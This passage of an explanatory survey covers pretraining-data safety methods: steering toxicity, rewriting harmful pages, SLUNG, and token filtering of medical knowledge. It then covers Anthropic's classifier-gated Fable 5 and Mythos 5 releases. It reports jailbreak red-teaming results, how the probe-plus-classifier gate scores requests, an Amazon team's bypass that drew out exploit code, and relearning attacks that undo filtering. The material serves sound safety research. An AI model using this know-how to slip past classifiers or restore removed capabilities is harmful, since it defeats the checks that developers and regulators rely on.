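| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Pairs of replies | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Weak steering reduced toxicity more in the 4chan model than medium steering did in the clean one, and it did less damage. The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model did about the same damage, so comparing them is fair. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the prompts in the table (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set (14.3 against 13.3).

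Li and colleagues explain the advantage by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to every other, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another.

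If the dot product of the directions for toxicity and informal speech is 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech, so the model starts to sound stilted. If the product is 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large, and the developer can push harder before doing damage. Li and colleagues propose that a model that has seen plenty of toxic text represents toxicity in a more separate direction.

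They first checked this in a small artificial network with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, where a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. In the language model, they trained a linear probe on each attention head to detect toxic text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on clean data, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering alters only the 30 best heads. This evidence is indirect, since a probe may detect a direction easily even if it overlaps with others.

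The experiment also lacks a useful control. The 4chan models were trained on more text in total than the clean model, and no model was trained on the same amount of harmless forum text in place of the 4chan text.

Even if the explanation is right, the benefit depends on who controls the weights. Someone who downloads the 4chan model can run it without steering, and it is then more toxic than the clean model. The method makes more sense for a closed model, whose developer can steer every reply. Some evidence suggests it would help against jailbreaks there. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful prompts against the 4chan model, compared with 46% against the clean model. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% against both.

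### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied whether models obey harmful requests, rather than whether they produce toxic language. They scored web pages for safety from 0 (safest) to 5, then pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights, treating the riskier pages differently across models.

In one treatment, the researchers deleted every page that scored above 0. In another, they had a language model rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages, scoring 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and says why, and then into short educational articles about the ethics involved.

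After ordinary refusal training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless school maths problems, which can make models less likely to refuse.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
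| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting the riskier pages from the training data made the model slightly less safe than leaving them in, while rewriting some of them lowered its measured rate of unsafe responses by 10 points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

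Another version inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model wrote a reply, a search procedure dropped the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that tag. This reduced the success rate to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tags were added only in fine-tuning.

The rewritten pages support the inevitability argument less than they seem to, because they teach the model about harm without showing it the original harmful text. The model may need an explanation of why lynching was wrong, but not the writings of people who defended it. The later steps in the table also gave the model a lot of practice at refusing, which could account for much of their effect.

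In Dombrowski and colleagues' terms, the success rate mainly measures compliance rather than accuracy. A model trained only on safe pages may comply with more harmful requests but give less useful answers. The comparison of pretraining texts did not test for this.

Five of the same researchers studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They first trained some models on safe pages alone, then added the rewritten pages and refusals after 20% or 60% of pretraining. They trained one model on the full mixture from the start and another on only safe pages throughout.

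- Straight after pretraining, the models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that read only safe pages was the least safe.
- After fine-tuning on maths, switching at 20% worked best.
- With the tags and the search procedure, starting at the beginning worked best in both tests. Against automated jailbreaks, however, switching at 20% or 60% was better.

The models that switched earlier were also trained on more of the safety material, so the effects of timing and quantity can't be fully separated. But Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make a model safer. A model could spend 60% of its pretraining on safe pages and still do well, so if models need to learn about harm, they apparently don't need to start early.

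In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an outside group found that the released model kept most of its refusals after maths fine-tuning. An ordinary model of the same size with the same refusal training did not, and its rate of obeying harmful requests rose by 11.58 percentage points.

However, the safety-pretrained model averaged only 27.42% on tests of general knowledge, common sense and maths, well below the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues had reported no loss of ability, but their baseline was models they had trained on their own unaltered data. Shang and colleagues used a separately released model as the baseline, so the gap may not be due entirely to the safety measures.

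Shang and colleagues then used the safety-pretrained model as a teacher. The ordinary model wrote replies to prompts based on the safety material, and the teacher corrected its predictions token by token. The ordinary model also had the usual refusal training. Fine-tuning it on maths then raised its rate of obeying harmful requests by only 5 points, and it averaged 48.20% on the general tests. So a model can gain much of this durability after pretraining, which weakens the case for adding it during pretraining.

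These tests mostly used harmless fine-tuning, which is easier to withstand than a deliberate attack. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models from *Safety Pretraining* and did not find them consistently harder to corrupt.

### Learning to read toxic text without writing it

The inevitability argument assumes that a model able to recognise harmful text will also be able to produce it. Ordinary pretraining encourages both abilities, because a model learns about a text by learning to predict every word of it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, SLUNG, that lets a model learn from toxic text without learning to write it.

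A classifier first marks the risky parts of each document. The model still reads the whole document, but the training treats risky and safe tokens differently. Let p_i be the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. Ordinary training minimises

L = −Σ log p_i, summed over all tokens.

The first version of SLUNG, called masked, adds up the same quantity over the safe tokens only. The second, called unlikelihood, also penalises the model for expecting risky tokens:

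L = −Σ_safe log p_i − Σ_risky log(1 − p_i).

Suppose a forum user insults someone and a moderator replies, "That comment breaks our rules." Suppose also that the model gives an insulting word in the comment a probability of 0.3. Ordinary training assigns that word a loss of −ln 0.3, about 1.20, which falls as the word becomes more likely. Masked training assigns it no loss. Unlikelihood training assigns it a loss of −ln 0.7, about 0.36, which falls as the word becomes less likely. In all three cases, the model learns to predict the moderator's reply with the insult in view. Recognizing the insult helps the model predict that reply, even if nothing rewards it for writing insults.

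Wang and colleagues tried this on OLMo 1B, a fully open model whose developers had already filtered toxic text out of its training data. They replaced about 5% of the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. To test how well the model recognized toxicity, they trained linear probes on its activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

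Ordinary training on the Reddit text improved recognition but made the model much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG recognised toxic comments better than that model did and wrote far less toxic text. The advantage remained after all the models received instruction training. A model trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences got no better at recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic sentences and not just from more Reddit text. Li and colleagues' experiment lacked a similar control.

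The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit text slightly worse than the masked version did. Penalising a model for toxic words may also push it away from the ordinary language around them.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the risky tokens.

| Training | Replies containing a name | Fully correct answers |
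|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model's figure is high because it copies names from the questions. The SLUNG models answered many questions about people whose names they almost never wrote. The masked version did this even though training never penalized it for writing the names.

This weakens the inference that a model that understands toxic language can also produce it, because a fairly simple change to the training separated the two abilities. But Wang and colleagues measured what the models normally write and did not run a relearning test. A model that represents toxic language well might need only a little fine-tuning to start producing it. If so, SLUNG is a form of suppression and would offer limited protection once someone had the weights.

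The experiment with names also shows why the method would be hard to use for virology. The models could not easily name an author but had learned the author's profession and books. A model that correctly answers questions about a dangerous protocol would still be dangerous, even if it never writes the protocol out. Withholding words helps when the words themselves do the harm, as with abuse or copyrighted text.

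### How much toxicity has in common with other dangers

Toxicity is mostly a way of using common words, so a model that has learned ordinary English already has most of what it needs to write an insult. Filtering can therefore make insults less frequent but not impossible. Even with the strictest filter, Longpre and colleagues' model scored 55.0 for toxic output when the prompt was toxic, compared with 84.6 without a filter. Deleting toxic text thus loses some of a model's ability to recognise abuse without removing its ability to produce it. The trade-off may be different for technical knowledge, where a model has to learn particular facts before it can do harm.

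Whether a remark is abusive can depend on irony, on who is speaking, or on an unstated stereotype, and a model probably needs to see many examples to pick up on these. A request to make a virus more contagious is usually easier to recognize because its subject is explicit.

Toxicity may be a better guide to misalignment because deception, like toxicity, is a behavior. A model trained without any stories about deceptive AI might still be able to deceive people but be worse at detecting when someone is deceiving it.

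The models are also very small by 2026 standards. Longpre, Li, Maini, Wang and their colleagues all trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. A larger model might need fewer examples to recognise abuse, so filtering would weaken that ability less, but it might also work out how to be abusive from fewer examples, as Wu predicted. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

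## Removing medical knowledge and still teaching refusal

Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were worse at recognising it. This seems to support the second premise of the inevitability argument, that a model must know a harmful subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this more directly by removing medicine from the training data and then trying to teach the model to refuse medical questions. A model that had learned almost no medicine refused about twice as many of these questions as a model that knew the subject.

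The researchers chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. They wanted a model that was bad at medicine but still good at biology, the field closest to it. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

### Filtering words instead of whole documents

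O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, which discards a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering also misses medical remarks in documents about other things. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so removing every document with any medical content would discard more than three-quarters of the corpus.

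A model can learn from short fragments in its training data. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional short quotations in English documents.

Token-level filtering deals with fragments directly. A classifier estimates how likely each token is to be medical and marks those above a threshold. Suppose a page about dairy farming contains the sentence "The farmer caught brucellosis, which causes recurring fever, so he sold the herd." The classifier marks "brucellosis, which causes recurring fever". Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling the marked tokens during training.

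The first is to mask the loss on the marked tokens. The model still reads the whole sentence, but training neither rewards nor penalises its predictions of those tokens. The masked version of SLUNG uses the same calculation, which Wang and colleagues designed to help a model understand text that it would not write. Here that understanding is a drawback, because a model that reads about brucellosis to predict "so he sold the herd" may learn something about the disease.

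The second method, token removal, also replaces each marked token with a blank placeholder. The model then reads "The farmer caught", a row of blanks, and "so he sold the herd". It learns nothing from the medical words, but it has to make sense of text with gaps.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained models with 521 million weights, using filters that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

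### What the filtered models had lost

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the largest size in the study, token removal produced a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering.

A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. Prediction error falls very slowly as compute rises, roughly as L = a · C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small number. If L_f is the filtered model's error on medical text and L_b is the error of an ordinary model trained with the same compute, then

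slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α).

A moderate difference in error can produce a very large slowdown. With an invented α of 0.05, an error 10% higher gives a slowdown of about 7, and an error 56% higher gives a slowdown of about 7,300.

The figure also probably involves some extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. An ordinary model with 1/7,000 of the compute would have about 22 million weights, fewer than the 61 million in the smallest model in their main series.

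Tests of what the models could do are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams, one used for admissions in India and one for licensing doctors in the United States. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology.

The researchers also asked the models everyday health questions and used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least 10 times rarer. When asked how adults get botulism, the ordinary model correctly named bacteria in contaminated food. The document-filtered model linked botulism to food but named the wrong germs. The model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the one trained with token removal described botulism as a problem with cell division.

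These models were weak. Even without filtering, smaller ones did so badly on the exams that the researchers could not use their scores, so the evidence that filtering works better at larger sizes comes only from prediction error.

### Teaching medicine back

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the ordinary model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen text. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many.

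Before the attack, RMU looked like the strongest safeguard, with an error on medical text about three times that of token removal. That error then fell steeply within a couple of fine-tuning steps. Earlier relearning tests showed the same pattern.

Glarou and Jaggi later tested token removal independently and found a smaller advantage over document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took nearly nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering (13 divided by 1.5). In Glarou and Jaggi's, it took 1.26 times as many at 113 million weights and 2.16 times as many at about 1 billion. Model size may explain part of the gap, since the advantage grew with size and Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was smaller than Rathi and Radford's. They also used a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Undoing token removal in their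 largest model took only 0.23 million tokens of fine-tuning, equivalent to at most several hundred documents of a few pages each.

Filtering puts larger models further behind in medicine, but larger models need a smaller share of their original training data to catch up. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain how both can happen. As a filtered model improves at everything else, an unfiltered model of the same general quality pulls further ahead of it on the missing subject. But the filtered model also learns much of what it needs to pick up that subject quickly as it improves. Marosi and Antal note that fine-tuning restored Rathi and Radford's baseline with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens.

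Their clearest example is chess. They trained models only on games in which no king was ever in check, then tested them on positions with a check. The legal reply these models ranked highest matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with ordinary training. Training on games without checks had given them most of what they needed to choose a good reply.

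Marosi and Antal also filtered 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-weight model. Of the programs it wrote, 18% would compile, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. Further training on unfiltered text, equal to 13% of the original training, raised this to 37%, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model at that point.

Some subjects are easier to infer than others. A model can work out a lot about check from the ordinary rules of chess, but it can't learn the correct dose of a drug by reading about farming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from the harmless text that a filter lets through. Even in chess, though, models that had never been trained to respond to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as models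 that had learned it and then lost it.

### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

A model that knows no medicine may still try to answer medical questions, as the reply about botulism shows. A developer would want it to decline instead, to avoid misleading people and keep its behaviour predictable.

Rathi and Radford started with their largest models, which they had already trained to hold conversations. They fine-tuned each one on two kinds of example:

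- Health questions that people commonly type into search engines, each followed by a one-sentence refusal.
- General requests with no medical content, each followed by a normal reply.

They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds. A model that had generalized correctly would refuse the health questions and answer the rest.

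| Pretraining | Health questions refused | General requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice as many as the ordinary model | No notable increase |
| Masking | Slightly fewer than the ordinary model | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than general requests | Almost as often as health questions |

The token removal result contradicts premise 2, at least when the aim is to refuse a whole subject. The model had almost no useful medical knowledge, yet it learned to refuse medical questions better than a model that had plenty.

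If token removal roughly doubled the refusal rate, the ordinary model refused at most about half of the health questions, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Commercial models usually get much more thorough refusal training, which might shrink or eliminate the difference. Rathi and Radford also did not test whether the refusals withstood jailbreaks.

The poor result for document filtering depended partly on the form of the refusal. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers taught the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Compared with no filtering, token removal again did much better, masking did about as well, and document filtering did only slightly worse. The model trained with document filtering no longer refused many general requests.

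### Telling familiar text from unfamiliar text

Removing medical knowledge made medical questions easier for the model to recognise, which is surprising because filtering toxic text made toxicity harder to recognise. Rathi and Radford think the two tasks are different. A model with no medical training can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. But a model that has never read an insult has still read most of the words in it, so it has to notice that someone is using familiar words abusively.

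The researchers first trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the ordinary ones, and the gap was smaller in larger models. So a model's activations can clearly show that a text is medical even if the model can't answer questions about it.

If the model is only detecting unfamiliar text, it should struggle to tell one unfamiliar topic from another. The researchers tested this with papers on neurology and infectious disease, which their filter was meant to remove. Token-filtered models were much worse than ordinary models at telling the two apart, although they could still distinguish either from non-medical text. Document-filtered models did better, perhaps because their training data still contained more medical passages.

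This supports the explanation, but only in models with 61 million weights. Larger models might do better, as they did at separating medicine from everything else. The test also used probes instead of refusals, so nobody has shown that a larger model would fail if a developer taught it to refuse questions about infectious disease and answer questions about neurology.

Masked models had medical words in their training input but never learned to predict them, and they refused slightly fewer health questions than the ordinary model. Learning to refuse health questions may therefore depend more on whether medical words appeared in the model's input than on whether it learned to produce them.

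A model that relies on unfamiliarity to decide what to refuse could make two kinds of mistake. It might refuse harmless questions about any subject it doesn't know. The experiment would not have revealed this, because its general requests were about ordinary things. The model might also fail to recognize a medical question in everyday language. Before refusal training, when the researchers asked the token-removal model how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that a cold involves low temperatures. A model that misreads a question like this may fail to refuse it, though its answer would not be useful.

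### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues offer a different explanation for why filtering worked well against biological knowledge but poorly against toxicity and the tendency to comply with harmful requests. Maini, Li and their colleagues had suggested that a model sometimes needs to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true only of propensities, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

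The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better in broad domains of knowledge than in narrower behaviours. This fits the idea but does not explain it.

The two explanations are compatible because they mostly answer different questions. Rathi and Radford's explanation is about how a model recognises a subject, while O'Brien and colleagues' is about whether filtering stops the model from doing harm. The explanations are hard to test separately because medicine and biology are bodies of knowledge with their own vocabulary, whereas toxicity is a propensity that uses common words. A good experiment would vary the vocabulary independently of whether the target is knowledge or a propensity. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

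| Experiment | If unfamiliarity is what matters | If knowledge versus propensity is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove precise facts written in everyday words, such as the rules of a board game, then teach the model to refuse questions about them | It refuses unreliably | It refuses reliably |
| Remove a kind of abuse that uses its own distinctive slang, then teach the model to recognise it | It recognises the abuse easily | It struggles to recognise the abuse |
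| Remove both medicine and astronomy, then teach the model to refuse only medicine | It refuses astronomy too | It has no particular reason to refuse astronomy |

Neither paper includes experiments like these. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their filtered models to refuse, so their idea is a hypothesis about both their own results and other people's.

The first experiment matters most for choosing which dangers to filter. Virology has many technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, but an attack on a computer system may use the same commands and programming language as routine maintenance. If unfamiliarity makes refusal easy to teach, success with medicine is weak evidence of success with cyber security.

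### Which part of the system has to recognise harm

According to the inevitability argument, some part of the system must recognise harm, but that part can be separate from the model that writes the answer. For example, Rathi and Radford's filter is a classifier with 224 million weights that labels medical tokens, and it scored an F1 of 0.894 on ordinary web pages.

F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged tokens that really are medical, and recall (R) is the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. Then

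F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1. Suppose a set of pages contains 1,000 medical tokens. The classifier flags 950 tokens, and 872 of them are medical. Its precision is 872/950 (about 0.918), its recall is 872/1,000 (0.872), and its F1 is about 0.894.

Another classifier could get the same F1 by flagging 1,190 tokens, of which 979 are medical. It would miss 21 medical tokens instead of 128, but wrongly flag 211 harmless ones instead of 78. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would usually prefer the second classifier, so F1 alone does not show how safe a filter is. The score also depends on labels produced by other software, and some of those labels are wrong.

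The classifier can be small because it only outputs a probability for each token, which is easier than answering a medical question. The researchers built it by training two small language models, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, and fitting a linear probe to their combined activations. The classifier outperformed a general-purpose model with 395 million weights, which scored 0.812.

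The classifier learned some medicine, since half of its pretraining text came from medical papers. But those papers made almost no difference to its performance. General web text, which includes some medicine, was enough for smaller versions of the classifier to reach an F1 of 0.880 on web pages, compared with 0.877 when the medical papers were added.

The labels also depended on medical knowledge. The researchers used Claude and the internal features of a model with 9 billion weights to decide which words were medical, and both had far more medical knowledge than the models being trained. They expect labelling to become harder as the models being filtered catch up with the best available labellers. So the argument still partly holds for the system as a whole, because some person or model needs enough knowledge of a dangerous subject to define its boundaries, though that knowledge can stay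 with the developer.

Users of an open-weight model can run it without a classifier that screens their questions, but they cannot undo a classifier's filtering of the training data. Developers of closed models can use classifiers for both purposes.

Mistakes in the labels can still let dangerous material through. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made a good filter much less effective. A stricter threshold helped in larger models but somewhat reduced their general ability. Rathi and Radford also warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

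Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, propose a method that reduces the effect of labeling errors. It steers what the model learns about a chosen subject into a dedicated set of weights, which the developer can then delete. They used it to remove one language from a model trained on two, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When the labels contained errors, the method removed the target knowledge with less damage to everything else than filtering did.

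### What a developer gives up by refusing a whole subject

The health questions in the refusal experiment were harmless, and the models learned to refuse all of them. This shows that a model can recognise a subject without knowing its content, but not that it can recognise harmful questions about it.

Suppose two people ask how botulism gets into food. One preserves vegetables at home, and the other wants to poison somebody. A classifier that detects medical words and a model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar would each treat the two people the same way. A knowledgeable model might not tell them apart from one question either, but it could notice if later questions moved from preventing the toxin to producing it. To notice that, it needs to know something about how the toxin is made.

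O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that harm depends on context and that any boundary around dual-use knowledge leaves grey areas that people can exploit. They set the problem aside by using an existing test to define what their models should not know.

A separate classifier could learn to make finer distinctions, but the model behind it still couldn't help the person preserving vegetables if it had never learned about botulism. The inevitability argument is therefore much stronger in a narrower form: a model that helps with legitimate questions about a subject must know that subject, and will usually know some things that could also help with harmful questions, so developers can only restrict access to that knowledge.

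Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is difficult for dual-use information, where the developer cares about how the model uses what it knows. They still consider it the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. Their position is easier to accept for a narrow subject, such as ways of making a virus more contagious, than for virology as a whole. Filtering a narrow subject would deprive few people of legitimate help, but the material to remove is closely related to the material to keep, and the filtered models in this study were poor at telling related topics apart.

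## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one closed model with two levels of access

A developer that keeps dangerous knowledge in a model for legitimate users has to control who can reach it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic tried to do this by releasing one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that passed risky questions to a weaker model. Anthropic switched off some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which it released to a small group of vetted users.

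### One set of weights, two products

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months. In its launch announcement, Anthropic says it had strengthened the safeguards enough for a public release in the meantime.

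Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's replies to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says that in the rest, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5.

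Because the classifiers are separate from the weights, Anthropic can turn them off one subject at a time. Glasswing partners got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a version for biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Other protections apply more widely. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and at launch required all traffic to be kept for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

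One restriction at launch was invisible to users. Anthropic said it would limit the use of Fable 5 to develop competing models by making the model less effective, rather than switching to Opus (quoted in Willison, 2026). It could do this by altering the prompt or steering the model's activations, for example. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed the company had not announced silent interventions like this before.

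### How a request passes through the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to guard an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls Fable 5's classifiers an extension of its previous work, so they probably work much as the paper describes, although the paper's measurements may not apply to Fable 5.

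The "constitution" is a written set of rules about what the system should allow and block. Anthropic uses it to generate artificial conversations, then trains classifiers on them. A request to Sonnet 4.5 goes through these steps:

1. As the model writes its reply, a linear probe reads the model's activations and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues without further checks. This covers about 94.5% of traffic.
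3. If the score passes the threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores and stops the reply if the result is too high. (With Fable 5, the request would then go to Opus.)

The combined score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier,

where higher numbers mean that harm is more likely. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0, and a student asks how a toxin affects nerves. The probe gives 1.0, which is enough to call in the second classifier, and the second classifier gives −3.0. The combined score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so the student gets an answer. If the second classifier had given 2.0, the combined score would have been 1.45 and the reply would have stopped.

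The probe takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens so that one alarming word doesn't trigger it. The probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two worked better together because they tended to make different mistakes.

This is relevant to the inevitability argument. The probe uses the powerful model's own ability to recognise harm, so knowledge in the weights helps with gating. But the Haiku classifier does about as well from outside the model, and the medical experiments showed that an even smaller classifier can recognise a subject.

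Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs by paying people to attack them (red-teaming). Each attacker tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as thorough as those from a model without safeguards.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
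|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, with question and reply checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and reply checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The system refused 0.05% of real queries, compared with 0.38% for a version that Anthropic had described in 2025. It is clearly more efficient, but it may not be more secure than the third system, because even at the rate at which attackers found vulnerabilities in that system, they would have found only one or two in 198,000 attempts.

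Paid testers may also be less capable than the most determined attackers. Experts working outside the bounty scheme found universal jailbreaks (techniques that work on most questions in a subject) for the third system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. Two attacks on the older safeguards lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

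Fable 5's gate seems to catch much more ordinary use than Sonnet 4.5's did. A classifier that flags 0.05% of queries interrupts only about 1% of 20-query sessions. Fable 5's rate was under 5% of sessions, and Anthropic warned that its classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. Those classifiers had to cover hacking and most of biology, whereas the system in the paper covered only questions related to weapons.

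### The dispute over the June jailbreak

Before the launch, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours of testing. UK AISI made some progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. It said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone could use them on a large scale.

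On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. If so, their concern is easy to understand, since Anthropic had said the model could cause serious damage without safeguards.

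Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed nothing dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic warned that recalling models over findings like this would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

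Both sides could be right, because a safeguard can fail without giving an attacker anything useful. Anthropic's defence is a version of the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI used for the gpt-oss release, applied to a jailbreak. The comparison, which Anthropic ran itself, is good evidence that these answers added little to what attackers could already get, but weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced on a harder target.

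The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at the technique Amazon had reported. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

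### What the repair cost users

The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless coding requests and 10 harmful ones. With a high threshold, it might block 8 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold might catch the other 2 harmful requests but block 55 more harmless ones. The margin also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may only unlock harmless requests. Anthropic classed the Amazon bypass as this kind of jailbreak.

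In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The post's main example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that did so today would score 0 because every security scanner can already detect it.

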